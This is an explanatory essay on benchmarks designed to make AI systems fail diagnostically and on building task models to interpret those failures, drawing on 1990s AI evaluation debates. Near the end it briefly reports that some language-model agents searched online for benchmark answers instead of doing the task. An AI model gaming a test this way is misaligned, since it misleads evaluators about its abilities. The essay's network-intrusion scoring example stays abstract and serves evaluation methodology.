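# Benchmarks built to be failed, and how a model of the task shows which parts of a system are critical

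## What is a benchmark, and why would anyone build one to be failed?

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare systems or to judge a single one. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is a well-known example. Researchers run an image classifier on the photographs and count how many it labels correctly. They keep the tasks fixed so that they can attribute any difference in results to the systems rather than to changes in the test conditions (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025, *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*).

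Most people who build a benchmark hope that some system will eventually do well on it. A few want systems to fail in ways that reveal what is wrong with them, and they choose the tasks accordingly. This can make sense because tests serve many different purposes, and what a score means depends heavily on which purpose the builder had in mind.

### Tasks, systems and scores

In June 1990, researchers met at NASA's Ames Research Center to discuss how to test agents, meaning programs or robots that sense their surroundings and act on them. According to the outline in Drummond, Kaelbling and Rosenschein (1991), *Collected Notes from The Benchmarks and Metrics Workshop*, a task specification must include the environment, the agent's inputs and outputs, and the criteria for judging its performance. In an example from John Laird's note for the meeting, the environment is a room with blocks in it,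 the goal is to stack them in the corner, and the agent has some way to see, move things and think.

According to Laird, a benchmark specifies part of the setup and leaves the rest to entrants. It might specify only the room and the goal, or it might also prescribe the camera and the robot arm, or limit the agent's memory. This choice affects what you can learn from the results. If entrants bring their own arms, a good gripper can make up for poor planning, and you couldn't tell from the score.

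Here, "system" means whatever is under test, including the model and any tools, prompts and software around it. Language models usually take agent tests inside a "harness", software that supplies prompts, memory and access to tools and interprets the model's replies. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* that two models' scores may differ because one model is more capable, because one suits the harness better, or because the environment changed between the two runs.

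A metric is the quantity that the testers record. For planners (programs that work out a sequence of actions leading to a goal), Howe and Dahlman (2002), in *A Critical Assessment of Benchmark Comparison in Planning*, list the usual metrics: how many problems the planner solves, how much computing time it takes and how many steps its plans contain. Even counting solved problems requires a decision about how long to let the planner run. Howe and Dahlman gave each planner 30 minutes per problem. Under such a limit, a planner that was one minute from the answer and a planner that would have searched forever both count as failures. A pass mark is a value of the metric that somebody has decided is good enough, and many benchmarks don't have one.

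A test bed is a simulated environment whose conditions the experimenter can vary. *Introducing The Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a very simple one, in which a simulated robot moves around a grid of obstacles and earns points by pushing tiles into holes. The experimenter can adjust how fast the world changes, how predictable it is, and how the robot behaves, including how it divides its time between thinking and acting. Tileworld becomes a benchmark only when someone fixes the settings and a scoring rule.

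Phoenix, which David Hart and Paul Cohen presented in the 1990 workshop notes, is a more elaborate test bed. It simulates forest fires in Yellowstone National Park, and the programs under test direct bulldozers to contain them. An experimenter can vary the wind speed and the amount of fuel each bulldozer carries (independent variables), then measure the area of forest burned and the number of houses lost (dependent variables).

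Pat Langley added in the same notes that one can also vary the system, by disabling a component and observing the effect. Langley thought that real-world problems give little help in separating the causes of good and bad performance, because researchers can't vary the conditions at will. Cohen and Adele Howe argued in a note against relying on benchmarks alone. They likewise wanted researchers to measure the suspected causes of performance as well as performance itself, which is all that a benchmark score measures.

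This kind of control makes it harder to show that results generalize. Steve Hanks, a planning researcher, objected that the agents in two Tileworld experiments had at most four possible actions and perfect, free information about their world, so somebody still had to argue that the results would carry over to anything more interesting. *Ecological Validity* (Cohen, 1995) quotes his objection at length. Cohen agreed that well-controlled experiments risk being irrelevant, but thought the risk was avoidable and that the best protection was to start from a research question that other people also want answered.

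### Four purposes

People test systems for at least four reasons. The most familiar is to decide whether a system is good enough for some use. For example, a bank might refuse to release a customer-service assistant until it handles 95 out of 100 typical requests correctly. This kind of test is a qualifying benchmark, and it needs a pass mark.

People build diagnostic benchmarks to make systems fail in ways that reveal the cause. One of the Phoenix scenarios could serve as an item in such a benchmark. It begins with a single fire, and then the wind picks up and changes direction, so the danger shifts from the forest to populated areas. If a program contains the fire in a steady wind but loses the houses when the wind turns, its designers should look at how the program notices changes and revises its plans.

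Builders also make tests hard so that there will still be something to measure next year. One way is to collect problems, run current systems on them and discard any that the systems solve. Current systems fail the resulting difficulty-selected benchmark by design, but the builders didn't choose the items for what the failures would reveal.

Finally, testers may want to confirm that a system cannot do something dangerous. A developer might check whether a model can guide a beginner through making a biological weapon, hoping that it can't. A test like this, where failure is reassuring, is an inability test.

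Researchers usually group these purposes differently. Burden and colleagues, for example, sort the motives for evaluation into comparison, understanding and assurance. Diagnosis falls under understanding, and making room for progress mostly serves comparison between successive generations of systems. Qualifying benchmarks and inability tests would both count as assurance, even though the people running them hope for opposite results.

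It is also not always easy to tell a benchmark's purpose from the test itself. In a chapter for the OECD, Cohn and Hernández-Orallo had raters classify 36 benchmarks, competitions and datasets. The raters agreed easily on whether each one was meant to promote research or to certify that a system meets a standard, and nearly all were for research. They agreed much less on whether the builders wanted a quick improvement on the state of the art or had a longer-term goal. That distinction is close to the question of how much failure the builders expected, which the published descriptions apparently often don't answer.

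### One score, four meanings

Suppose a developer sets up 100 practice computer networks, each with a security flaw, and tells an AI agent to break into them. The agent gets into 40 of them.

Suppose a security firm wants to use the agent to check its clients' networks and has set a pass mark of 90%. The agent doesn't qualify, and it wouldn't have qualified with a score of 60% or 85% either. The firm doesn't particularly need to know which networks the agent failed on.

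An engineer trying to improve the agent learns almost nothing from the total score, but a great deal from which networks the agent entered. Suppose 50 of the 100 networks take one step to enter, and the other 50 are the same except that the agent must find a password on one machine and use it on another. The agent scores 40% if it enters any 40 networks. If it enters 38 of the one-step networks and 2 of the password networks, the engineer has good reason to suspect the way it carries information from one step to the next. If it enters 20 of each, the engineer has much less reason to suspect this.

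A research group that wanted to measure agents' progress would be fairly content with this result. The forty successes show that the tasks are possible, and later agents still have sixty networks to succeed on.

But perhaps the developer built the networks to support a claim that the agent is incapable of such attacks. Then 40% refutes the claim, and even 1% would have. The developer wanted zero, and even that would deserve some suspicion, because a fault in the harness could have produced it.

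### Sussman's anomaly

Even a small test can produce informative failures. Sussman's anomaly is a single problem with three blocks, and it exposed a limit of a whole class of planners.

The name comes from Gerald Sussman, whose doctoral thesis, *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition* (1973), presented a problem-solving program called HACKER that improved with practice. HACKER worked in the "blocks world", which consists of a table, some blocks and a hand. The hand can lift only one block at a time, and it can't lift a block with another on top of it.

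When HACKER had two goals, it achieved one, protected the result from interference and went on to the other. Sussman's *Progress Report* gives an example where this fails at first. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. HACKER starts by putting A on B. It then has to move B onto C, but it can't lift B without taking A off, which would undo the result it is protecting. HACKER repairs the plan by swapping the order, putting B on C before it puts A on B. This works if all three blocks start on the table.

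Now keep the same goal and change the starting position. C sits on top of A, and B stands alone on the table.

- **Starting with A on B.** C is in the way, so the hand moves C to the table and puts A on B. To get B onto C, the hand must now take A off again.
- **Starting with B on C.** Both blocks are clear, so the hand puts B straight onto C. But C is still on A, which leaves A at the bottom of the pile. To free A, the hand must take B off C again.

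Whichever goal a planner achieves first, it has to undo that goal to achieve the other. The easy solution is to move C to the table, put B on C, and then put A on B. The teaching notes *BLOCKS WORLD* list this as six steps, counting each lifting and placing separately. A planner that goes back to repair the damage can also solve the problem, but if it begins with A on B it needs ten steps, including four to stack A on B and take it off again.

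In the short solution, the planner starts on "A on B" by moving C, then has to leave that goal unfinished while it works on "B on C". Some planners can only join a complete plan for one goal to a complete plan for the other. *Exercise 10.8* in AIMA-exercises, a collection that accompanies a standard AI textbook, calls these planners "noninterleaved" and explains that people considered the problem anomalous because the noninterleaved planners of the early 1970s could not solve it.

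Very little could explain the failure except the assumption that a planner can finish one goal before it starts on the next. HACKER could clear and stack blocks, and it could build this same tower from a different starting position. Researchers therefore also knew what to change. Sacerdoti (1975), in *The Nonlinear Nature of Plans*, represented a plan as a set of steps whose order stays partly open, so that the planner doesn't commit too early to finishing one goal before another.

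According to Howe and Dahlman, the problem was the leading benchmark in planning for many years, and every new planner had to solve it. A problem that had been valuable for making programs fail had become a standard test, and not a demanding one. Howe and Dahlman cite work by John Slaney and Sylvie Thiébaux, who found that the best-known blocks-world problems are atypical, with short plans and best solutions that are easy to find.

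The anomaly also doesn't explain what makes the blocks world hard in general. Gupta and Nau (1992), in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, proved that finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, which roughly means that nobody knows a method that stays fast on every large case. They traced the difficulty to a different situation, which they called deadlock. Without deadlock, a simple strategy easily finds a shortest plan, whether or not the problem contains interactions like Sussman's. Sussman's three-block problem revealed an assumption in a family of programs, but it doesn't measure how hard planning is.

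### The Yale shooting problem

Hanks, the critic of Tileworld, had earlier helped to produce a similar embarrassment for logicians. In 1986 he and Drew McDermott, both at Yale, published the Yale shooting problem, which concerns reasoning about change. Most facts stay the same after any event (loading a gun doesn't change the color of the walls), and nobody wants to write them all down. Logicians therefore assumed by default that facts persist, and preferred accounts of events with no unnecessary exceptions.

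In the story, somebody loads a gun, waits and then fires it at Fred, who is alive. Firing a loaded gun at Fred kills him, so any reader concludes that he dies. That account has one exception to persistence after the loading, which is that Fred stops being alive. In a rival account, the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and Fred survives. This account also has one exception, which is that the gun stops being loaded.

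The default rule gives no reason to prefer either account, so it follows only that one of the two happened. Running the same logic on a faster computer would have produced the same useless answer. Hanks and McDermott showed that several leading formalisms for default reasoning had the same problem. People reject the rival account because nothing in the story would cause the gun to unload itself, but a rule that only minimises exceptions does so regardless of what causes them.

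## Why does a failed test explain so little without a model of the task?

The failures on Sussman's anomaly and the Yale shooting problem were unusually easy to interpret because the problems were so small. When an agent fails a program-repair test, by contrast, the results look the same whether it lacked an ability the repair requires, misread an ambiguous instruction, ran out of time, or wrote a correct repair that the scoring software rejected.

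To choose between such explanations, you need a task model, an explicit account of what the task demands and how its features and the system's design together affect success. Some AI researchers argued for something like this around 1990, though their complaints were mostly about successes rather than failures.

### Demonstrations and hypotheses

"Benchmarks Are Not Enough" is Paul Cohen and Adele Howe's two-page contribution to the 1990 NASA workshop, reprinted by Drummond and colleagues. Cohen and Howe thought AI researchers had come to treat evaluation as only measuring performance. Researchers would typically say that the field needed some capability, describe a program that ought to provide it, and then show the program providing it. Cohen and Howe called these "Look Ma, no hands" demonstrations, a phrase they attributed to John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI. They thought benchmarks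 would at least have everybody demonstrate the same thing, but the results would still only be demonstrations.

They also worried that researchers who aim for a score tend to treat any behavior that lowers it as a bug and remove it, even though some of those behaviors might have led to a new hypothesis. With HACKER, for example, a programmer who only wanted a better score on block stacking could have added a special rule for the troublesome three-block case, and nobody would have learned anything about the assumption behind the failure.

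Cohen and Howe wanted hypotheses about why systems behave as they do in particular environments. AI researchers claimed that one thing was sufficient to produce another, but they rarely compared that explanation with its rivals. Suppose a planner with a new kind of memory solves 80 of 100 benchmark problems, and an older planner solves 60. The designers credit the memory, but if they also wrote the new planner in a faster programming language, it may have solved more problems because it could try more possibilities before the time limit. To find out, they would have to run the new planner without its memory, or record how often it used the memory on the problems that only it solved, but they can report a benchmark score without doing either.

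In the note, Cohen and Howe allowed that benchmarks "might be designed to anticipate causal hypotheses", which fairly describes a diagnostic benchmark, but they didn't explain how to build one.

In *Testing Heuristics*, Hooker (1995) complained of the same problem in a neighboring field, the study of heuristics, which are rule-of-thumb methods for problems too large to solve exactly. Researchers raced their algorithms against each other and learned which was faster, but not why. Racing also required polished code, which took time they could have spent on more experiments.

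### A survey of 150 papers

Cohen next tried to count how many researchers had hypotheses at all. Cohen (1991), in *A Survey of the Eighth National Conference on Artificial Intelligence*, reports on a large AI conference held in Boston in the summer of 1990. One reader went through the 160 papers, left out ten that he didn't understand or couldn't fit into the scheme, and recorded what each of the others was for and how its authors tried to convince people. These are some of the counts:

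| What the authors did | Papers (of 150) |
|---|---|
| Gave at least one example | 133 |
| Described trials beyond a single example | 63 |
| Demonstrated performance | 45 |
| Stated a hypothesis or prediction | 25 |
| Reported an unexpected result | 8 |
| Reported a negative result | 4 |

The claim that a program works didn't count as a hypothesis, because almost every paper made it. Proofs about how slowly an algorithm might run in the worst case didn't count either, because they don't show how it will do on ordinary problems. One hypothesis that did count was Pollack and Ringuette's suggestion that a component of their Tileworld agent, whose overhead outweighed its benefits, might become worthwhile if the world changed faster. Further experiments could have proved that wrong.

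The reader also sorted the papers by subject. In 104 of them, the authors worked on formal models and algorithms, usually with abstract problems like Sussman's. In another 37, they built larger systems, mostly for more realistic tasks. Only eight papers combined the two kinds of work, and even that figure is generous, because three of the eight joined a system to an algorithm and not to a model. (One paper fitted nowhere.)

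Cohen thought this split explained the missing hypotheses, because the researchers with models weren't using them to predict how any system would behave, and those with systems had no models to predict from. The counts offer some support for this. Five of the eight papers that combined models with systems contained some sign of expectations to test, compared with 22% of the papers on models and algorithms and 11% of the papers on systems. But eight papers is a very small sample, and researchers who combine the two may be more careful anyway. Cohen acknowledged that the evidence for a causal link was indirect.

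Cohen also pointed out a more basic weakness in the survey, which is that many of the classifications were matters of judgment and no second reader checked them. Cohen couldn't be confident that someone else would have sorted the papers in much the same way, and asked for volunteers to find out. Cohen's expectations might also have influenced the results, although at least one result contradicted them. Cohen had expected system builders to demonstrate performance more often than other researchers, but among papers that described repeated trials, 36% of those on systems demonstrated performance, against 91% of those on models and algorithms.

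The main finding would be hard to overturn, however, because a second reader would have to find three times as many hypotheses as the first for even half the papers to contain one. The comparisons between small groups are much less certain.

### A failure has many suspects

Cohen also complained that demonstrations don't test anything. If a team announces that its program can schedule deliveries, it hasn't refuted anybody, because nobody had claimed that such a program was impossible. But perhaps one failed schedule refutes the claim that the program can schedule deliveries, just as one black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white.

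A failed test doesn't by itself show what caused the failure, for a reason that the French physicist Pierre Duhem explained in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906). A physicist can't predict the result of an experiment from one hypothesis alone. The prediction also depends on other theories, on the instruments working properly and on nothing else interfering. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the other assumptions is false, but logic doesn't identify which. Philosophers call this the Duhem problem.

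Twice in the nineteenth century, astronomers saw a prediction fail without knowing why. Uranus was straying from the path they had calculated using Newton's laws. They suspected that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune. Mercury was straying too, so they looked for another unseen planet, but there wasn't one. In 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity. The two failures were similar but had quite different causes, and astronomers couldn't have used the size of the error to tell them apart.

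Now take the agent that breaks into practice networks. Suppose it fails on one of the password networks, and the engineer suspects that it can't carry the password from one machine to the next. The engineer would have expected success only if all of the following were true:

- The agent can carry the password forward.
- The harness gives the model the whole password and doesn't cut it off.
- The second machine is running.
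- The agent has enough time to finish.
- The scoring software recognizes a successful break-in.

The failure shows that at least one item on this list is false, or that the list is incomplete. It doesn't show that the first item is false, though that may be the only one the engineer cares about.

Names can hide how little a failed test explains. In 1976, Drew McDermott complained about "wishful mnemonics", where a programmer calls a component "the scheduler" and then describes whatever it does as scheduling. Cohen found the habit still common in 1990. Similarly, if the builders of a benchmark call it a planning test, readers will tend to take every failure as a failure to plan.

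Repeating the test helps rule out some possible causes of failure. In *Hypothesis Testing for Complex Agents*, Bryson, Lowe and Stein recommend analysis of variance, a method from experimental psychology. A robot's performance may vary with the lighting or its starting position, so researchers test each robot many times and compare the differences between robots with the differences between runs of the same robot. If a single robot's results vary enough, its lead over another robot may be luck. But this works only for disturbances that vary from run to run. If the harness cuts off the password every time, the agent will fail every time, and the statistics will show a consistent failure without identifying the harness as the cause.

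To find a constant fault like that, someone has to suspect the harness and check it, which is much easier with a written model. Cohen's group once predicted the most efficient order for solving problems in the Phoenix firefighting simulator, but found that it worked badly in one of four conditions. They checked the model's description of the environment, then traced the error to a single assumption about the program.

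A good model also lets researchers predict failures. In a paper included in Cohen's survey, Oren Etzioni studied PRODIGY/EBL, a planner that learned by explaining its own problem solving. Etzioni thought its success depended mainly on "nonrecursive" explanations, roughly those in which explaining how to reach a goal doesn't require explaining the same kind of goal again. Etzioni then altered the blocks world to remove the structure that made such explanations possible, and the planner did worse, as expected.

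This result alone doesn't show why performance declined, because the altered blocks world might have been harder in some other way. Etzioni therefore wrote a second program that extracted nonrecursive explanations directly from the problems' structure. It matched PRODIGY/EBL's performance on the problems that PRODIGY/EBL's developers had used. If such explanations were enough to produce the original performance, it is more plausible that losing them caused the decline.

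### What one failure is worth

You can calculate how much a failure shows. Suppose the engineer thinks there is an even chance that the agent lacks the ability to carry a password forward. Agents without it fail the test 90% of the time and occasionally get in by guessing. Agents with it also fail 60% of the time, because of problems such as time limits and broken machines.

Imagine 200 agents, half with the ability and half without. Of the 100 without it, 90 fail. Of the 100 with it, 60 fail. That makes 150 failures, and 90 of them, or 60%, come from agents that lack the ability. As a formula,

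P(missing | failed) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.6.

So a failure should move the engineer only from 50% to 60%.

Next, suppose the engineer repairs the harness, allows more time and checks that the machines are running. Agents with the ability now fail only 10% of the time. The 200 agents produce 90 + 10 = 100 failures, and 90 of those come from agents without the ability. A single failure now raises the probability that an agent lacks the ability from 50% to 90%. Agents without the ability fail as often as before, so the whole improvement comes from capable agents failing less often.

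With the first test, the engineer would need six independent failures in a row to get past 90%, but repeated failures often aren't independent. If the harness cut off the password the first time, it will probably do so the next five times too.

A success on the first test would have been more informative than a failure, which is a problem for anyone who built the test to learn from failures. Of the 50 agents that succeed, 10 lack the ability, so a success lowers the probability that the agent lacks it from 50% to 20%.

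The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo has developed a related idea, the severe test, which doesn't require a starting probability. Karl Popper used the term before her. In Mayo's version, a result is good evidence for a claim only if the claim has passed a test that it would probably have failed if it were false.

Suppose the agent fails, and the claim is that it lacks the ability. If the claim were false, the agent would have succeeded 40% of the time on the first test and 90% of the time on the second. So the second test would probably have exposed a false claim, but the first probably wouldn't have. Now suppose the agent succeeds, and the claim is that it has the ability. Even the first test is a fairly severe test of this claim, because an agent without the ability would have failed it 90% of the time. The same test can therefore be a severe test of one claim and a weak test of the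 opposite claim.

Mayo objects to judging evidence by how probable it makes a hypothesis, so she wouldn't endorse the calculation with even odds. But on either approach, the engineer needs to know how often capable agents fail for other reasons. The engineer can't get that figure from the agent's score, and needs a task model to identify those reasons and measure or estimate their effects.

### Can't researchers just build things and see what happens?

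As Cohen recounts, Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, two prominent builders of AI systems, argued in 1987 that too much theory too early would do harm because "premature mathematization keeps Nature's surprises hidden." They thought people understood intelligence so poorly that most of the important surprises were still to come, so researchers should put their hypotheses into programs, run them and learn from what went wrong.

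Cohen and Howe quoted Lenat and Feigenbaum with approval in their workshop note because they too disliked programs that couldn't surprise anyone. But by the time of the survey, Cohen had noticed that nobody can be surprised without first expecting something, and that an expectation has to come from some model of the program. The survey also gave little sign that building programs was producing many surprises. Only 24 of the 150 papers reported negative or unexpected results or examined their results further.

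Cohen seems right about this, but the two sides disagreed less than it sounds. Cohen accepted informal models and exploratory experiments, and Lenat and Feigenbaum wanted programs to embody hypotheses. A benchmark builder can reasonably start by running systems on all sorts of tasks and looking for odd failures. The builder then needs new tasks to test any explanation, because an explanation based on the original failures would fit them even if it were false.

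Matt Ginsberg, another AI researcher, made the opposite objection, that building systems was premature and theory should come first. He compared AI to medieval chemistry, in which no amount of ingenuity would turn lead into gold until somebody invented nuclear physics. Cohen replied that the field needed both theory and systems, since people could use systems to check the assumptions in their models.

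In practice, though, the models often came after the systems. MYCIN, a medical program, used "certainty factors" to represent confidence in a conclusion, and researchers worked out what these meant in terms of probability about a decade later. Cohen admitted this was a problem and suggested developing models and systems together.

Other critics said that the behavior of complex programs was unpredictable in principle, so designers could only try variations and keep the ones that worked, as evolution does. Cohen answered that you can predict roughly how a system will perform without modeling all of it. You may only need to model one critical component, such as a bottleneck. For example, if a restaurant has one small oven, you can predict trouble with the roast dinners on a busy Sunday without modeling the whole restaurant.

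This answer works well when there is a bottleneck that somebody can find, but less well when many parts each matter a little and affect one another. Bryson and colleagues give the example of two changes to a system, one of which helps only when the other is present. Researchers who test each change separately will miss this. They could test every combination, but ten possible changes make 1,024 combinations. Cohen had few worked examples to show how often a simple model would be enough.

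### What makes a task possible

David Chapman, who also wrote a position paper for the NASA workshop, objected to the kind of model researchers tended to have in mind. They described a task by listing its difficulties, saying that the world was complex and uncertain and could change before the agent finished thinking. Chapman had once done the same in a paper with Philip Agre on Pengi, a program that played the video game Pengo.

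Chapman came to think that such lists made the problem look harder than it was. If all you know about a task is that it is fast and uncertain, you can do little but search an enormous number of possible actions. But people and animals act sensibly, so real tasks must have features that make them manageable.

In Pengo, for example, objects moved only a short distance in the time Pengi took to react. Few of them mattered at any moment, and those few were usually easy to spot, so Pengi could ignore nearly everything else. Chapman guessed that these features explained Pengi's success, but said a definite answer would take research on many different tasks.

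Toy worlds often lack this kind of help. Experimenters usually add random noise evenly to a simulation, whereas real-world events have patterns that an agent can exploit without knowing their causes. Chapman thought toy domains were "too hard because they are too simple". For example, a simulated town without street signs is easier to program than a real town, but an agent would find it harder to locate the post office there.

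To meet Chapman's objection, a task model should include what makes the task possible as well as what makes it hard. Otherwise the Duhem problem gets worse. An agent that gets lost in the simulated town may be able to find its way around a real one, but a builder whose model lists only difficulties won't think to check whether the simulation is missing signs. Chapman concluded that no single domain could serve as an accurate benchmark, and wanted a set of domains that varied in the help they offered as well as in their difficulties.

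### Do results from simple worlds carry over?

Even if researchers know exactly why an agent failed in a simple world, the reason may not matter anywhere else. Steve Hanks had this doubt about Tileworld, and he, Martha Pollack and Paul Cohen took up the issue in "Benchmarks, Test Beds, Controlled Experimentation, and the Design of Agent Architectures" (AI Magazine, winter 1993).

In a passage that *Ecological Validity* quotes, Hanks points out that Tileworld results depend on the assumption that experimenters can study one aspect of the world in isolation, such as how fast it changes, and that what they learn will still hold when the other simplifications are removed. Tileworld agents didn't have to consider the indirect effects of their actions, and their goals hardly interfered with each other. A strategy that copes well with rapid change under those conditions might fail when reaching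 one goal makes another harder.

Cohen compares Hanks's complaint with one that the psychologist Ulric Neisser made in 1976 about experiments that show people an image for a tiny fraction of a second. Outside the laboratory, people almost never see something with no surroundings and nothing before or after it. Neisser accepted that such experiments might reveal something about how vision works, but doubted that the results had much to do with ordinary seeing.

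Cohen's advice to start from a research question that other people also care about doesn't fully answer Hanks. He gave a better reply in the survey, where he argued that the strongest results hold up in many different environments, and that researchers need a model to work out where a result ought to hold so they can test it there. If a model implies that an agent's trouble with rapid change doesn't depend on whether its goals interfere, somebody can build a world with interfering goals and check. Hanks's assumption then becomes another hypothesis to test, though his doubt stands until someone tests it.

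Some researchers preferred to use real robots instead of simulations, for reasons that Bryson and colleagues review. A simulation never has the full complexity of the world, and whoever builds it has already decided what the problem is. The same researcher may design both the simulated world and the agent, which makes it easy to be fooled. But robots' senses and movements are much cruder than an animal's, so they too face a simplified version of the animal's problem. Robots are also so expensive that researchers struggle to run many trials.

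### The same argument about language models

The shortage of performance testing didn't last. Pat Langley called for more of it in a 1988 editorial, and major machine-learning conferences later came to expect many tables of results, usually followed by a statistical test. But Chris Drummond (not the Drummond who edited the workshop notes) thinks researchers ignored most of Langley's advice, as he explains in *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science (Revisited)*.

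Cohen and Howe would have recognized much of the debate about evaluating language models in 2025 and 2026. Wu (2026), in *Hard Benchmarks Should Not Become Coding Tricks*, describes the review of a task meant for a benchmark of scientific agents. Everybody knew that agents failed the task, but the reviewer wanted to know whether they "failed for the right reason". Wu worries that a task can be hard merely because its builders have hidden arbitrary details that an agent has to guess. This is the Duhem problem again, and Zhu, Sun and colleagues describe the same problem in comparisons between models when they warn about harnesses.

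Successes have also become harder to interpret. Evaluators reading logs have caught some agents searching online for the benchmark instead of doing the task. An agent that finds the answers this way can pass without the ability. In the password example, this would lower the 90% failure rate among agents that lack the ability, making every result less informative.

Hanks's doubt also still applies. A practice network with one planted flaw is a simplified environment, much like Tileworld, and somebody has to show that an agent's weaknesses there are the ones that matter on a company's real network.

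The systems have changed the most. When a prediction failed because a program didn't satisfy one of the task model's assumptions, Cohen recommended changing the program, which was possible because people had written it by hand. Developers train language models, so they can't simply edit one to satisfy an assumption. But rerunning the tests is far easier than it was with robots. The engineer with the password problem can put the password in the agent's instructions, rerun the agent on the same 50 networks overnight and see whether it still fails.

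## What does a model of a task contain?

The engineer with the password problem needs to know how the chance of a break-in depends on the network and on the agent's design. A list of the task's features is a reasonable start, but it isn't enough. After the 1990 NASA workshop, Drummond and colleagues listed nine attributes on which agents' tasks differ, including deadlines, sensor reliability and whether the world changes on its own. If you know only that a task has deadlines and unreliable sensors, you can't tell how badly a particular agent will do, or whether better sensors would help.

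Cohen wanted models that could answer two questions:

- If you change the system's design, how will its behavior change?
- If you change the environment, how will its behavior change?

Milind Tambe and Paul Rosenbloom, whose work Cohen praised, could answer the first question for programs made of if-then rules. Such a program constantly checks which rules apply, and this can become impractically slow as the rules gain conditions. Tambe and Rosenbloom showed that if each attribute of an object has only one value, the checking time grows only in proportion to the number of conditions. This restriction makes the rules less expressive. Other researchers at the conference knew that expressive languages are slow to reason with, but that general fact doesn't show which part of a program to change.

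Cohen built a method around such models and called it MAD, for modelling, analysis and design. It has seven activities:

1. Assess which features of the environment affect behavior.
2. Model how the environment and the design cause the behavior.
3. Design or redesign the system.
4. Predict how it will behave.
5. Run experiments to test the predictions.
6. Explain unexpected results, and correct the model or the design.
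7. Extend the model to similar systems, environments and behaviors.

None of the 150 papers in Cohen's survey reported all seven, and Cohen didn't insist on the order. His own group had to get the Phoenix firefighting program running before they had anything to model. They set aside some design decisions for later review, and a model they built afterwards suggested that the agents shouldn't fight several fires at once.

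Task models come in many forms. Engineers draw fault trees, which show how small failures combine into a large one, and education researchers have written out the faulty procedures that pupils follow in arithmetic. A model can also be an equation, a profile of the task's demands or a template for creating tasks.

### An equation for mistakes

One of Cohen's example answers to the second question comes from work on scheduling the Hubble Space Telescope. Its schedulers had to plan 10,000 to 30,000 observations a year, and by one estimate their first program would have taken over three weeks to schedule one week of observations. A neural network by Adorf and Johnston did much better, but it wasn't clear why. In *Minimizing Conflicts* (1992), Minton, Johnston and colleagues describe how they found the reason.

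Minton and colleagues studied the network on the puzzle of placing n queens on an n-by-n chessboard so that no two share a row, column or diagonal. Ordinary programs add one queen at a time and backtrack when they get stuck. The researchers first guessed that the network did well because it didn't search in a fixed order. They tried a program that searched at random, which beat simple backtracking but did far worse than the network.

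Their second guess was that the network does well because each of its moves uses information about the whole current arrangement, including its faults. A program that adds one queen at a time doesn't have this information. To test the guess, they wrote a short program that starts with all the queens on the board, picks one that is under attack and moves it to the square in its row where the fewest other queens attack it. This "min-conflicts" rule behaved much like the network and was simple enough that they could work out when it would fail.

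In general terms, the problem has a set of variables (the queens), and each has k possible values (the columns). Constraints link each variable to c others. Minton and colleagues assume that there is exactly one solution, and write d for the number of variables that currently have the wrong value. They also assume that a wrong value conflicts with the current value of any linked variable with probability p, independently of the rest. A mistake means choosing a value that the program will have to change again later. The derivation is short:

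1. The solution contains no conflicts, so a variable's correct value can conflict only with variables that are themselves wrong. It therefore has at most d conflicts.
2. A wrong value can conflict with any of the c linked variables, so it has pc conflicts on average.
3. The rule chooses the value with the fewest conflicts, so it can't make a mistake if every wrong value has more than d.
4. Suppose d is smaller than pc. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about sums of independent random quantities, the chance that a given wrong value has d or fewer conflicts is at most exp(−2(pc − d)²/c).
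5. There are k − 1 wrong values, and any of them could cause a mistake, so multiply by k − 1:

Pr(mistake) ≤ (k − 1) · exp(−2(pc − d)²/c)

Suppose that k is 4, p is 0.3 and c is 50, so a wrong value has 15 conflicts on average. If 5 variables are wrong, the exponent is −2 × 10²/50 = −4, and the chance of a mistake is at most 3 × 0.018, or about 0.055. If 10 are wrong, the exponent is −1 and the bound is about 1.10, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1.

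It would be wrong to conclude that the rule fails when 10 variables are wrong. Hoeffding's inequality is convenient but often loose. Under the same assumptions, the number of conflicts follows a binomial distribution, so you can also add up the exact probabilities that a wrong value has d or fewer conflicts and multiply by three:

| Wrong variables (d) | Bound from the equation | Bound from exact probabilities |
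|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.055 | 0.002 |
| 7 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 0.24 |

With 10 wrong variables, the rule still chooses correctly at least 76% of the time. Even the last column may understate how often the rule chooses correctly, because the correct value often has fewer than d conflicts, which makes it more likely to be chosen.

A designer can use the equation to decide what to test. For a problem with a known solution, the designer can spoil 5 variables, then 7, then 10, and change nothing else. If the rule makes mistakes 20% of the time when 5 are wrong, at least one of the model's assumptions must be false. At 10 the equation allows any result, so only a test can show how the rule does. The designer can also hold d fixed and reduce c, since the bound weakens as variables have fewer constraints.

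Minton and colleagues saw the effect of c when they used the rule to color graphs. The task was to give each point one of three colors so that no two linked points matched. The rule colored densely linked graphs easily, but on sparse ones, with about four links per point, its chance of success fell roughly exponentially as the graphs grew.

The equation also helps answer Cohen's first question, because d depends partly on the program's design. When the program placed its queens carefully at the start, only about 13 out of a million were under attack, and it needed about 50 repairs whatever the size of the board. With random placement, the number of repairs grew in proportion to the size of the board.

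### Adding up difficulties

Minton and colleagues could derive their equation because they knew the exact structure of the problem. Nobody knows the exact structure of an exam question or a typical request to a language model. Psychologists who study tests have therefore used people's results to estimate the effects of a task's features.

They often start with the Rasch model, in which a person has an ability θ, an item has a difficulty β, and the chance of success depends only on the difference:

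P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − β)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. You can estimate an item's difficulty this way, but you don't learn why it is difficult. In 1973 the Austrian psychologist Gerhard Fischer proposed the linear logistic test model, which breaks the difficulty into parts. Fischer applied it to calculus problems, where the parts were the rules of differentiation that each problem required. Apart from a constant that sets the zero of the scale, the difficulty is

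β = q₁η₁ + q₂η₂ + …

where each q is the number of times the item requires some operation, and each η is the difficulty that one use of it adds.

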